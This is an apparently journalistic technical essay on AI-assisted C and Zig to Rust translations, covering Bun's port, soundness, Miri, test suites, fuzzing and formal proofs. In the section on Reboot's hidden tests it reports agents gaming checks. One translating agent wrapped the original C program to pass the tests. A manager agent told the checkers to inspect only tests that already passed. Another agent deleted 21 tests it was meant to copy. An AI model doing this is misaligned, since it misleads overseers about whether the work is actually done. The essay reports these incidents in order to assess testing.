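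*Bun Rust Rewrite* (Abhay's KB, 2026) reports that the proposed fix, pull request 30728, marks `init` as `unsafe`. Each caller then has to write `unsafe` and take responsibility for keeping the buffer alive. This labels the function accurately but doesn't make any caller correct. In a discussion on the programming site Lobsters, *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged* (opened by tuananh), one participant argued that it would be better to give the type a lifetime tied to the bytes, so that the compiler can check that the buffer stays alive.

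Bun's developers proposed exactly that repair for a second fault of the same kind. Sumner, in *picohttp*, a pull request of 21 May, shows that the type for HTTP headers had the same hole. Its functions were safe to call, yet two lines of safe code could free the buffer and then read a header from it. The repair changes the signature:

```rust
fn new(name: &[u8], value: &[u8]) -> Header                     // before
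fn new(name: &'buf [u8], value: &'buf [u8]) -> Header<'buf>     // after
```

The label `'buf` is a lifetime. It now appears in the type of the result, so the compiler rejects any program that uses the header after freeing the buffer. The repair adds no work at run time because lifetimes exist only during compilation.

This change made the code safer, even though it raised the number of `unsafe` keywords, the usual measure of safety, from 406 to 436 in the files that Sumner counted. Some parts of Bun keep headers for longer than the compiler can verify. They used to do this silently, but with the new type they have to call an `unsafe` function that drops the lifetime, next to a comment explaining why this is safe. Three copying functions that safe code could misuse also became `unsafe`.

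The repair was also incomplete. An automated reviewer, CodeRabbit, pointed out that the safe function `build_request` still returns a request whose type lets callers keep it forever, although its data can become invalid much sooner. Sumner replied that the problem predated the pull request and needed a separate change. CodeRabbit then saved an instruction not to flag the function again.

### A broken guarantee, or a stage in the port

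Programmers disagreed about how much this matters. On one reading, Bun broke the main guarantee that Rust offers. The Lobsters participant who wanted a lifetime complained about the amount of `unsafe` in Bun and about Bun wrapping it unsoundly in safe code. Unsound code marked as safe may be worse than code with no safety guarantee, because a Rust programmer who sees no `unsafe` has good reason to stop worrying, while a Zig programmer has to be careful with every pointer.

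On the other reading, any port from an unsafe language looks like this halfway through. An engineer in the tuananh thread, who was converting several large C and C++ codebases, wrote that "unsafe everywhere" is always the first stage. Code written in another language rarely keeps to one mutable reference at a time or records which pointers may be null. The engineer added that `unsafe` merely documents what the original program was already doing. Jarred Sumner likewise wanted a faithful port of Bun first and planned to reduce the `unsafe` after version 1.4 shipped. `PathString` goes wrong only if a caller frees the buffer too early, which would have been just as bad in Zig.

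The second reading is a good defence of thousands of unsafe blocks, but it doesn't really cover `PathString`. A sample of first-stage code posted by the same engineer declares the translated function as `pub unsafe fn`, as does C2Rust's output. Bun's `init` still behaved like Zig but left out `unsafe`, as finished Rust would, so it wasn't first-stage code in this sense.

The compiler couldn't reject code that misused `PathString`. This matters even if Bun is an application and no outsider ever calls `PathString`, because an agent will most likely write the next caller inside Bun. The maintainers can't keep up with the agents' proposals, so the project relies heavily on the compiler to reject bad ones.

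### What Miri can find

Miri runs a Rust program in an interpreter instead of directly on the processor. It keeps a record of every block of memory, including whether the program has freed it, which bytes hold a value and which pointers may use it, and it checks each operation against this record. In the `PathString` example, Miri records a new block when the program creates `buffer` and marks it as freed at `drop`. When `slice` builds a reference into the freed block, Miri stops with an error. An ordinary run might well print the right path, because nothing has reused the memory yet.

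Besides the use of freed memory, Miri detects accesses past the end of a block, use of uninitialised data, misaligned pointers, invalid values (such as a boolean that is neither 0 nor 1) and data races between threads. It also reports memory leaks.

Bun added Miri three days after the merge. Changelog's *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) lists the commits of 17 May. They include a command that runs Miri on selected parts of Bun and a fix for a serious fault in the `HiveArray` collection type. Another commit fixed undefined behaviour in a function that any JavaScript program can call. When a script read a UTF-16 file, Bun loaded the bytes into a list and then relabelled the list as 16-bit numbers. Rust requires a program to free memory with the same alignment it used to allocate it, and bytes and 16-bit numbers have different alignments. The mismatch does no visible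 harm with many memory allocators, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it.

However, Miri can't check most of Bun. It can't run most C or C++ functions and doesn't support networking, while about 20% of Bun is C++ and much of the rest serves network requests or interacts with the JavaScript engine. The repaired header code passes Miri, but the functions that parse HTTP headers are in C, and only Bun's JavaScript tests exercise them. According to Sumner, by July Miri was checking a growing part of the code on every change.

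Miri's developers document limits even for code it can check. Rust has no complete specification, so Miri uses its own approximation of what counts as undefined behaviour. Each run also tests only one of many possible executions. An option repeats the run with 64 different random seeds, which vary memory addresses and thread timing, but this still covers only a small sample of the possible executions.

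The Rust project's documentation states that Miri "fundamentally cannot ensure that your code is sound". This is because soundness concerns every possible caller, including those nobody has written yet, and Miri can only run existing ones. If every existing use of `PathString` keeps its buffer alive, Bun's whole test suite could run under Miri without an error even though the function is unsound. The bug report proved it unsound by adding a new caller. A Miri error therefore proves that something is wrong, but a clean run only shows that Miri found no errors in what the tests executed.

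### Undefined behaviour that the translation added

`PathString` carried an old risk over from Zig. Translation can also create undefined behaviour that the original didn't have, because Rust has a rule about mutable references that Zig's ordinary pointers don't. A `&mut` reference promises that nothing else touches the same data while it is in use, and the optimiser relies on that. This made-up example shows what can go wrong:

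```rust
fn handle_event(&mut self) {
    if self.closed { return; }
    run_callback();               // may close this same connection
    if self.closed { return; }    // the optimiser may delete this check
    self.write();
}
```

`run_callback` runs a user's JavaScript, which may close the connection through another pointer, so the code checks `closed` a second time. But `&mut self` requires that no other pointer is in use, so the optimiser may treat `closed` as unchanged and remove the second check. The program could then write to a closed connection. A direct translation of correct Zig can therefore fail in Rust, and only in optimised builds. The `debug_assert!` regression also disappeared in debug builds.

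Bun's agents searched the port for this pattern before the merge. michaellady reports from the deleted audit notes that they began with 277 suspicious places and had 73 left after a first round of trying to dismiss them. The agents then read the compiler's machine code. It was demonstrably wrong in 23 places and happened to be right in another 46, although the Rust there still had undefined behavior and another version of the compiler might handle it differently.

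Bun also changed the program that generates much of its connecting code, so that the functions JavaScript calls now receive a shared reference by default, which does not guarantee exclusive access. However, two days after the merge, michaellady found one of the 23 cases unrepaired in the main codebase. The notes had listed four similar functions with the same prescribed fix, but the agents had applied it to only three.

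### Bun's count of its own unsafe code

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an audit of the port on a page labeled "AI generated". According to the audit, the port contained 13,365 unsafe blocks, of which about 9,300 could be removed. The other 4,000 or so would have to stay, mostly because they call C or C++ code.

The total comes from a single text search that anyone can repeat, but classifying the blocks took more judgement. The audit sorts them into 15 patterns. For the four largest, two AI classifiers independently read individual blocks, and a third decided where they disagreed. The figures for the remaining patterns are estimates. The rule for calling a block removable was strict as written. The replacement had to make it impossible for safe code to cause undefined behaviour in a release build, so checks that run only in debug builds and wrappers that just hide the problem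 didn't count.

The two biggest patterns show where the port fit Rust poorly. In one, objects access themselves through raw pointers. In the other, casts turn a shared reference into a mutable one, which Rust normally forbids.

The audit also lists safe functions that are "wrong today", each with a sequence of calls said to trigger the fault. Its eight-step plan puts these first and notes that fixing them won't change the count. That is the right order, and Bun deserves credit for publishing the list. But AI models from one company wrote, reviewed and audited the code, so they may share blind spots. I would treat the 9,300 as a reasonable estimate and the listed faults as leads that someone can test by running each sequence.

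By July the total had hardly changed, at about 13,000. This fits the plan to clean up after the release, and fixing soundness problems can raise the count, as the header repair showed. But it does mean that most of the clean-up was still to be done a few weeks before Bun 1.4 came out.

To compare projects of different sizes, people divide the count by the amount of code, and the result depends heavily on what they count. *AI and Rust triggers*, a thread on the FreeBSD forum, quotes a narrower search that found 10,428 unsafe blocks in Bun, along with a tally of 732,281 lines of Rust, or 929,213 with comments and blank lines. Bun has 11 to 18 unsafe blocks per thousand lines, depending on which numbers one combines.

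Even a carefully measured density of unsafe code mostly shows how close the code is to C. Bun makes this point by comparing itself with other JavaScript runtimes written in Rust. A package that only connects Rust to a C++ engine has the highest density, and a runtime with its own engine in Rust has the lowest. Deno, Bun's closest competitor, keeps its connection to the engine in a separate package, and much of the rest is written in TypeScript, so a count that omits that package makes Deno look better than a fair comparison would. One participant in the Lobsters thread who had worked on Deno suggested that it would be more useful to look at how little of the unsafety reaches the functions that the rest of the program calls.

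The size of an unsafe block is also a poor guide to whether it is sound. Sumner reports that about 4% of Bun's Rust is inside unsafe blocks and that 78% of those blocks are a single line. The unsafe block in `PathString::slice` is also a single line, but it was unsound because of a signature elsewhere in the type that contains no `unsafe`.

### Unsafe first, safe later

Several C-to-Rust translators take the first-stage argument literally. They first translate the C faithfully into openly unsafe Rust, then remove the unsafety piece by piece while keeping the program working. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful versions.

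ENCRUST starts from C2Rust's output and works through the functions one at a time, beginning with those that call no others. For each, a language model writes two functions. One contains the logic and uses safe types, and the other is a thin wrapper that keeps the old name and the old raw pointers. This is a shortened version of the example that Sim and colleagues give:

```rust
fn quotearg_safe(name: &CStr, count: &mut c_int) {
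    let s = name.to_str().unwrap_or("");
    *count += s.chars().filter(|c| *c == '"').count() as c_int;
}

pub unsafe extern "C" fn quotearg(name: *const c_char, count: *mut c_int) {
    let name = CStr::from_ptr(name);
    let count = &mut *count;
    quotearg_safe(name, count)
}
```

The rest of the program still calls `quotearg`, so nothing else has to change yet. ENCRUST then compiles the entire program and runs all its tests. If the new pair still fails after five attempts, ENCRUST restores the old unsafe function and moves on to the next one. After it has tried every function, a conventional program removes the wrappers and makes callers use the safe versions directly. An agent that can edit the whole codebase then handles what remains, such as global variables that many files can change.

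The wrapper is marked `unsafe`, as Bun's `init` should have been, but the example turns a name containing invalid Unicode into an empty string, so the function finds no quotation marks in it. A C function that goes through the bytes would count any that are there. The code is memory-safe but wrong in the same way as Gemini's password check.

Mixing C and translated Rust also creates memory hazards. If a translated function takes ownership of a string that C code allocated, Rust frees the string when the function ends, and an untranslated function that still holds the pointer then reads freed memory. ENCRUST therefore instructs the model to write code that copies such data and never takes ownership of it. The tests usually catch violations, but Sim and colleagues acknowledge that those in untested code go undetected.

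Another hazard escapes the compiler and usually the tests. C programs sometimes store a function's address without its type. If ENCRUST changes that function's parameters, the code still compiles, but a later call through the stored address passes the wrong kind of data. ENCRUST searches the source text for such addresses and leaves those functions to the agent.

Sim and colleagues tried the system on seven standard GNU command-line tools and eight libraries, totaling 197,706 lines and 2,366 functions. They report a substantial drop in unsafe constructs in all 15 programs, with every test still passing. EvoC2Rust, an earlier system for whole projects, produced no compiling version of any of the seven command-line tools. The eight libraries came without tests, so the team used a fuzzer to generate 1,000 inputs for each, a modest number for a library. Having fewer unsafe constructs and passing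 tests doesn't establish soundness, but the results do show that much of the unsafety can be removed from a real C program without breaking the behavior its tests cover.

SACTOR also works in two steps, but uses a language model for both. According to Sim and colleagues, the model first writes unidiomatic Rust that preserves the C program's behaviour, then rewrites it to eliminate the unsafe blocks. Conventional program analysis supplies hints about what each pointer is for, and the tests link the Rust to C code to check the result end to end. The Rust from the first step is probably easier to read than C2Rust's output, but less certain to be faithful to the C, because C2Rust follows fixed rules.

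Fixed rules don't guarantee that cleaned-up code will behave like the original either. CRUSTS, an older tool that reduces unsafe code in C2Rust's output, has 220 rewriting rules, 22 of which only approximate the original behaviour.

### Vulnerabilities that Rust doesn't rule out

A sound translation can still be insecure. SafeTrans, another system in Sim and colleagues' survey, has a model repair compiler errors and then runtime errors, using worked examples for each type of error. A vulnerability that causes neither kind of error doesn't trigger a repair, so it can carry over from C to Rust.

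Safe Rust still allows several familiar kinds of vulnerability. If a program unpacks an archive without checking the filenames, an attacker can use a name like `../../config` to overwrite files elsewhere on the disk, as in any other language. Safe Rust also permits memory leaks, which an attacker can sometimes use to exhaust a server. Integer overflow remains a partial risk because, in an ordinary release build, a number that grows too large wraps around to a small one. Bounds checks then keep safe code from writing outside its memory, but the program may still crash or accept a request it should have refused.

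Bun's port had similar problems. According to michaellady, a security review within two days of the merge produced 36 findings that an attacker could reach, in the package manager, parsers, network code and database drivers. At least one involved an archive that could write files outside its folder. A file-by-file port would carry over such a flaw unchanged, but it isn't clear how many of the 36 were already in the Zig version.

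The review also discarded three fixes that a tool had applied automatically. One didn't close the archive hole, another introduced a new use-after-free, and the third stored a reference to temporary data in a place meant for data that lasts as long as the program. The last two are lifetime errors, which safe Rust would normally reject, so they presumably used some of the port's remaining unsafe code.

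## What passing tests and fuzzing shows

The Rust compiler can reject a use-after-free, but it doesn't check whether a translated program still behaves like the original. People mostly check this by running the translation and looking at the results. Bun passed more than a million such checks and still had 19 known regressions, so it matters what the checks were and how the agents used them.

### The original program as a test oracle

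A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, called a test oracle. For most software, the oracle is an expected value that a programmer worked out in advance, such as 3 for the square root of 9. Working out these values takes time, and for complicated outputs it can be harder than writing the program.

The original program is an unusually good test oracle for a translation because it produces an expected output for any input. A tester can generate a million inputs, run both versions and compare the results without knowing the correct outputs beforehand.

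Comparing a translation with the original code can still give misleading results. Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes two ways this happened when the company Runtime Verification rewrote a small part of Linux in Rust. The code reads the list of video formats that a USB camera sends. It calculates the size of a frame by multiplying bits per pixel by width and height, using 32-bit signed integers, and dividing by 8. If the product is too large, the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined, but Linux's developers compile with an option that makes the number wrap around. In one case, the team had compiled its copy of the C without that option, so the C and the Rust gave different results. Recompiling the C with the option removed the mismatch.

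The team then found that the value both versions produced was wrong. For example, a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels at 32 bits per pixel gives a product of 2³², which wraps around to zero, so the driver records a frame size of zero. Comparing the two versions cannot reveal this error, because the translation reproduces it.

A translation can also fail an old test because it improves on the original. One of Bun's tests runs the parser for TOML, a configuration format, on 25,000 nested tables and passes only if the parser returns an error. Jarred Sumner reports that the Rust parser failed this test because it used less stack space than the Zig parser and read all 25,000 tables.

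### What Bun's test suite establishes

On Linux, Bun's test suite makes 1,386,826 assertions, or individual checks, in 60,624 tests across 4,174 files. When the agents first ran it on Bun's test servers, 972 files failed. Two days later, 23 still failed, and after another day and a half all of them passed on Linux. The macOS and Windows suites make about 1.26 million and 1.01 million assertions. Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running before he merged the port.

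The test suite is demanding. Some tests use up every network socket on the machine, some start about 10,000 processes, and one changes a web page 100 times to check that hot reloading picks up each change. Because the tests are in TypeScript, nobody had to translate them, so the agents couldn't introduce the same mistake into both the code and its test. Passing every test is good evidence that the Rust version does what the tests require in those 60,624 situations.

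However, the team also ran its suite on every commit of the Zig version, and by July the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig release. One of them leaked about 3 MB on every call to Bun's bundler. After 2,000 builds in one process, the Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. Bun already had many tests for memory leaks, but apparently none for this one. Since the Zig version could pass the suite with that many bugs, it isn't surprising that the port passed with 19 new ones.

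The most obvious gap in any test suite is code that no test runs. The suite can pass whatever that code does, even if it includes an empty function. Error handling often goes untested because testing it means filling the disk, exhausting the memory or cutting a connection at the right moment. Several of the leaks that Rust fixed in Bun were in this kind of code.

Concurrent code is harder to test because its result can depend on the order in which threads run. Each test run tries only one order, and a thousand runs may all try the same one. Most tests also don't measure performance, so a slow program passes if it finishes within the time limit.

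### Reboot's hidden tests

The best measurement of what a test suite can miss even when the code passes comes from Reboot, a translation system from researchers at Amazon and the National University of Singapore. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used it to translate six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language) from C into Rust with no unsafe blocks.

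Interpreters are hard to translate one function at a time, because a feature such as exception handling involves code all over the program. Reboot therefore shrinks the C program first. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, agents removed the command-line options, then regular expressions, then other features, until the program could do little more than run `print("hello")`. Each reduced version was a working interpreter with a reduced test suite. The agents then translated the smallest version into Rust and restored the features in stages. The code had to pass all the tests for one stage before they began the next.

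One agent writes the Rust, a second runs the tests and looks for cheating such as hard-coded answers, a third reviews the code, and a manager agent assigns the work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, translating each program took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. A person had to step in 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time.

One of the researchers also spent 10 to 20 hours per program on a second test suite, writing about ten tests by hand and adding more with a coding agent. The expected outputs came from the original C program. Reboot never had access to these tests.

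| Program | Language it runs | Lines of C | Supplied tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | Wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (91.8%) |
| awk | Awk | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (78.8%) |
| gnu-bc | A calculator language | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (78.6%) |
| mujs | JavaScript | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (74.8%) |
| picoc | A subset of C | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (69.5%) |
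| pocketpy | A subset of Python | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (61.6%) |

The translations passed every supplied test but failed about a quarter of the hidden ones. Gaps in coverage can't explain much of this, because the supplied tests covered 74% to 88% of the C code, about as much as the hidden tests did. The mujs translation failed a quarter of its hidden tests despite 88% coverage. Coverage measures only whether a line ran, and a line that handles one value correctly can still mishandle another.

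The agents kept changing the code until it passed every supplied test, so any finished translation would have had a perfect score on those tests, however well or badly the rest of it worked. The hidden tests had no influence on the code, so their results are evidence of how well it works.

Two translations of mujs passed all 187 supplied tests but performed very differently on Test262, the official conformance suite for JavaScript. Wang and colleagues ran both translations on the 9,853 Test262 tests that the C version of mujs passes. Reboot's normal translation passed 8,268 of them (84%), while one that the same agents made without first removing any features passed 3,538 (36%).

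The tests were also poor at detecting slow code. A version of awk made without the feature-removal step passed all 279 supplied tests but took about 71 times as long as the C program to run them. Reboot's normal translation of awk took 2.4 times as long, and its translations of all six programs took between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long.

One missing feature can fail dozens of tests, so the failure rate doesn't mean that a quarter of Reboot's code is wrong. The result also depends on who writes the tests. The two versions of mujs were 9 percentage points apart on the researchers' own hidden tests, compared with 48 on Test262. Each result comes from a single run with an outdated model, and current models would probably do better. But other systems have the same problem, as most of the faulty translations in Hassnain's study had also passed their systems' own checks.

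A larger test suite narrows the gap, but agents can also work towards passing a large one. Two Rust rewrites of curl, a widely used data transfer program and library, appeared in 2026, and the developer of the second reports spending $8,600 on it. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026), who maintains the original, points out that the agents had thousands of test cases to check against, so they only had to convert the C and then "polish until the tests work". Stenberg attributes curl's quality to years of use and feedback. A rewrite that passes the tests has kept the lessons from that experience that were turned into tests. How many of the other lessons it has kept depends on how closely the agents followed the C code.

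A similar contrast appeared in the TRACTOR programme. Intel's tool did well on small projects whose tests it could use, but most teams failed on libgit2, which the evaluators chose. Libgit2 is also far larger than those projects, so hidden tests explain only part of the difference.

Agents sometimes get around the tests. When Reboot tried to translate pocketpy without first removing features, the translating agent wrote a program that simply ran the original C version. Comparing outputs can't expose this, because both outputs come from the same program. Reboot's checks caught it, but on the next attempt the manager agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. In the mujs run, an agent removed 21 tests that it was supposed to copy, and a person had to intervene. Given these incidents, Sumner's check that Bun's tests were really running seems necessary.

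### Old vulnerabilities in mujs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether translation removes known security holes. They put 20 of mujs's 30 published vulnerabilities back into the current C code, had Reboot translate it, and ran the original attack inputs on both versions. They then read the code to see whether each flaw was really gone.

The translation eliminated 14 of the 20. Another four no longer corrupt memory but can still cause problems, usually a crash. In one of these, the C program allocates a buffer that is too small and writes past its end, while the Rust program calculates the correct, enormous size and runs out of memory. The last two remain in the Rust program and let an attacker exhaust the stack with deeply nested input, which safe Rust doesn't prevent.

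Testing with the attack inputs alone would have missed one of the two remaining flaws. The Rust program ran that attack without error, and the researchers found the flaw only by reading the code and using a build with less stack space. Some of the improvement may not be due to Rust. The translation of one function has a recursion limit that the C lacks, and the researchers warn that the model may have learned public fixes for old vulnerabilities during training.

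The strongest evidence against memory errors in this study is the absence of `unsafe`, rather than the results on the 20 inputs. The rule-based transpiler C2Rust also passed every supplied test on four of the six interpreters, but its output for those four contains between about 1,200 and 7,700 raw pointer declarations.

### Differential fuzzing

A fixed suite contains only the cases that somebody thought of. Differential fuzzing generates new ones and uses the original program to judge them. In outline, it works like this:

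```python
inputs = sample_files
while True:
    x = mutate(random_choice(inputs))   # change a few bytes
    if original(x) != translation(x):
        report(x)
    if reached_new_code(x):
        inputs.append(x)                # build on it later
```

The last two lines make the fuzzer coverage-guided. Random bytes rarely get past a parser's first check, so the fuzzer builds new inputs from those that get slightly further than the others. Klaus reports that 54,019 runs of this kind on the Linux camera code reached 93% of the branches the fuzzer tracks, with no mismatches left. To check that the fuzzer could detect a serious flaw, the team put an old vulnerability back into both versions. On the same input, the C version wrote outside its memory and the Rust version panicked.

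Google used the method on a larger scale for giflib, a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads and writes GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the project as a way to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities, and a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), describes the steps. Gemini translated the library into Rust, and engineers corrected its memory-ownership mistakes, particularly where C programs call the Rust code. The team then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files to check that both versions produced bit-for-bit identical images. It also ran a fuzzer for six days, testing 200 million inputs.

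The fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C. One was an unusual case that the decompression code handled badly, and the other was a write outside allocated memory. This is a common benefit of the method, because a mismatch shows only that two programs disagree, and whoever investigates it sometimes finds that the original is wrong. By the time outside researchers publicly reported the second fault, Google's own systems were already running the Rust version. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* places the fault in a function that overwrites an existing block of image settings without checking how much memory the block has.

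Judging by its name, that function, `EGifGCBToExtension`, is part of the code that writes GIFs, so decoding 30 million files, or many more, would probably never have called it. The same limit applies to the translation, because a comparison covers only the functions that the test program calls, in the order it calls them. Another program might use the library differently, for example by freeing an image earlier than usual, and the engineers had to correct Gemini's work on that kind of memory handling. The comparison would also have missed any error that both versions share, like the one in the Linux camera code.

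The news report names no error that got past these checks and doesn't give the number of mistakes they found in Gemini's Rust, so the project is better evidence about the method than about the model. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need human oversight. Google was confident enough to remove the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system. According to 何, the reason was Rust's memory safety. Without the sandboxes, any `unsafe` code at the boundary with C matters more.

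Bun's team added coverage-guided fuzzing after the merge. It runs continuously and covers every parser in Bun, including those for JavaScript, CSS, configuration files and version numbers. Sumner reports about 100 billion runs by July, which led to around 15 fixes. Claude writes the fixes and people review them. Sumner doesn't mention comparing the Rust parsers' output with that of the Zig parsers. Without such a comparison, a fuzzer mostly finds crashes and hangs, and can miss a parser that returns the wrong result.

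A program can still contain many vulnerabilities after years of fuzzing. Before the port, Bun's team already used the fuzzer Fuzzilli to test the JavaScript functions that Bun offers. Google also uses Fuzzilli on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared six months of Fuzzilli's results on V8 with those of BigSleep, a bug-finding system based on a language model. Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep found 45, with an overlap of only 25%. The share that both tools could have found is probably higher, at roughly 60% according to separate experiments. On either estimate, a good fuzzer had missed many vulnerabilities in one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world.

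### Comparing more than the final output

For some code, a comparison can check more than whether programs run correctly. In the web browser Ladybird, the Rust code had to match the old version's output byte for byte. The ported code turns a JavaScript program first into a tree that records its structure and then into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine runs. Kling compared both with the old version's, which would reveal an error in the tree even if the JavaScript program would have run correctly. Kling reported that every tree and all the bytecode matched, with no regressions.

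Kling's result is hard to compare directly with Reboot's 84%, even though Mujs also runs JavaScript and Test262 was available for both projects. Kling directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts and decided what the Rust should look like, while Reboot ran for days almost unattended. Reboot's agents could also redesign the program's internal data to suit Rust, which helped them avoid `unsafe` but left fewer intermediate results to compare. Ladybird's method has a drawback too, because the new code has to reproduce every oddity of the old code until the developers drop that requirement.

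*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents Rustine, a cheaper system for translating whole C projects. The paper counts assertions instead of tests, because a test without assertions passes as long as the program doesn't crash. Rustine's translations of 23 programs, the largest with 13,200 lines, passed 1,063,099 of 1,221,192 assertions, or 87%. The tests ran an average of 72% of the lines. Where some assertions still failed after Rustine's automatic repairs, a developer needed an average of 4.5 hours to fix them.

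Rustine's 87% is lower than Reboot's 100%, but readers can tell what it measures. However, the figure pools all the assertions, so a program with hundreds of thousands of them counts for far more than one with fifty. Rustine also translates the tests into Rust, and a mistake in a translated test can hide the same mistake in the code.

RustAssure, the system by Bai and Palit, uses symbolic testing. It treats each input as an unknown instead of a specific value, follows every path through a function, and builds a formula for the result of each path. It does this for both the C and Rust versions of the function, and a solver then searches for input values that make their results differ.

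Take the mistranslated parser check, which makes the Rust update the block size only if the old size isn't zero. A test that starts from a parser with a block size of 512 passes. A solver looks for values that satisfy

- *old* = 0 and *new* ≠ 0

because in that case the C stores *new* and the Rust leaves the size at zero. It finds an answer immediately.

Symbolic testing is useful for single functions but impractical for a program like Bun, which has too many paths to check. Thirty `if` statements in a row can produce 2³⁰ paths, about a billion. A loop of unknown length can produce an unlimited number, so symbolic testing tools usually stop after a set number of iterations.

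### How much a clean run proves

For inputs drawn at random from real use, there is a simple formula for how much a clean comparison establishes. Let *p* be the chance that one such input makes the two versions disagree. The chance that *n* independent inputs reveal no mismatch is

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If the failure rate *p* were 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no mismatch in *n* inputs would be about e⁻³, or just under 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

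For Google's comparison of 30 million GIFs, the limit is 3/30,000,000, or one in ten million. If a service decoded a billion images a day, up to about 100 of them could still come out differently. The team would have to compare three billion files to lower the limit to one in a billion.

This holds only if the 30 million files are a fair sample of what Google's systems will decode and had not already been used to repair the translation. Gemini repaired the Rust in several rounds during testing. If the same files guided those repairs, a clean result was partly a condition for stopping, as it was with Reboot. The effect is probably small here, since 3,000 lines of code can hardly be overfitted to 30 million files. A stricter test would use a fresh sample drawn after the last repair.

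The 200 million fuzzed inputs can't tighten the limit, even though there were more of them, because they are neither independent nor typical. A fuzzer derives inputs from one another and picks those that reach new code. A low failure rate also doesn't stop an attacker, who needs only one bad input and can search for it deliberately.

The formula can't give a meaningful failure rate when applied to Bun's Linux suite. It would put the rate below 3/1,386,826, or about one in 460,000, but programmers chose the assertions, often to cover a feature or an old bug, rather than drawing them at random from what users do. The assertions also aren't independent, because there are about 23 per test and those in the same test usually depend on the same setup. Finally, the agents kept working on the code until every assertion passed.

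Even a valid limit would be an average over all users. The port's filename limit never affects a small project, but it crashed Bun every time for a project with too many long filenames. To estimate that average, Bun's team could run a random sample of real users' programs on both the Zig and Rust versions and count the differences. If the team then fixed those differences, it would need a new sample to measure the result.

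## Proving that a translation is correct

Testing leaves some inputs untried, no matter how many files a team compares. A proof can cover every input, including those only an attacker would look for. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few programs had them. AI agents can now write them, and proving that a translation of a very small C program is correct costs about three dollars.

### Translation validation

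One way to guarantee correct translations is to prove once that the translator is correct for every program. Researchers did this for the C compiler CompCert, using the proof assistant Rocq, which checks every step of a formal proof. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. It was possible because a compiler follows fixed rules that researchers can prove correct one by one, whereas a language model has no such rules. C2Rust and similar transpilers do follow fixed rules, but Kim and colleagues report that nobody has formally verified any existing C-to-Rust translator.

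Translation validation avoids this problem by checking each translation against its source. Amir Pnueli and two colleagues proposed the idea in 1998, and others have applied it mainly to compilers. The check is the same whether a person, a transpiler or a language model wrote the translation, so nobody has to trust the translator. But someone has to repeat the check for every program, and again whenever the code changes.

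### What a bounded check covers

Kim and colleagues use a C function much like this one as an example. It copies an array, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbours:

```c
bool has_duplicate(const int *a, size_t n) {
    int copy[n];
    memcpy(copy, a, n * sizeof(int));
    sort(copy, copy + n);
    for (size_t i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (copy[i - 1] == copy[i]) return true;
    return false;
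}
```

The Rust translation replaces the local array with a `Vec`, Rust's growable array, and the loop with library calls:

```rust
pub fn has_duplicate(a: &[i32]) -> bool {
    let mut copy = a.to_vec();
    copy.sort();
    copy.windows(2).any(|w| w[0] == w[1])
}
```

VERT, a checker from 2025, compiles the C to WebAssembly, a portable low-level format, and converts the result to Rust by fixed rules. This second Rust version is the reference for judging the model's translation. VERT runs both versions on random inputs and then applies bounded model checking, which replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and uses a solver to search for any input that makes the two versions differ.

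In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the limit was 14 iterations. The loop in `has_duplicate` runs *n* − 1 times, so the check covers every possible array of up to 15 elements, but a translation that went wrong on the sixteenth element would pass. RustAssure, the symbolic testing system, also stops at a limit. Bun's filename list failed only after 270,272 names, far more iterations than either tool could unroll.

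### How R2C2 proves a translation

R2C2, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, has no such limit. It proves that the Rust program refines the C program, meaning that the Rust program can do only what the C program was allowed to do.

The existing formal definitions of C and Rust describe behaviour in incompatible terms, so R2C2 first compiles both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the standard Rust compiler and the C compiler Clang both produce before machine code. R2C2 switches off some optimisations, such as loop unrolling, that could add needless differences between the two results.

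The compiled programs still store their data differently. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3. The C version keeps its copy in twelve bytes on the stack and has the length in a separate variable. The `Vec` consists of a 24-byte header with a capacity, an address and a length, while the three numbers are elsewhere in memory. Comparing the two byte by byte would be pointless, so R2C2 relates both to the same abstract value, the list [3, 1, 3]. In simplified form, its definitions are:

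- Array(*p*, *n*, *list*): *n* is the length of *list*, and address *p* + 4*i* holds element *i*, for every *i* < *n*
- Vec(*h*, *list*): the header at *h* holds a capacity, an address *d* and the length of *list*, and Array(*d*, length, *list*) holds

The proof then follows the two programs side by side and shows that both copies keep representing the same list. C's `sort` takes two pointers and Rust's takes a pointer and a length, but R2C2 describes both as replacing a list with its sorted version. So after the sort, both copies represent [1, 3, 3].

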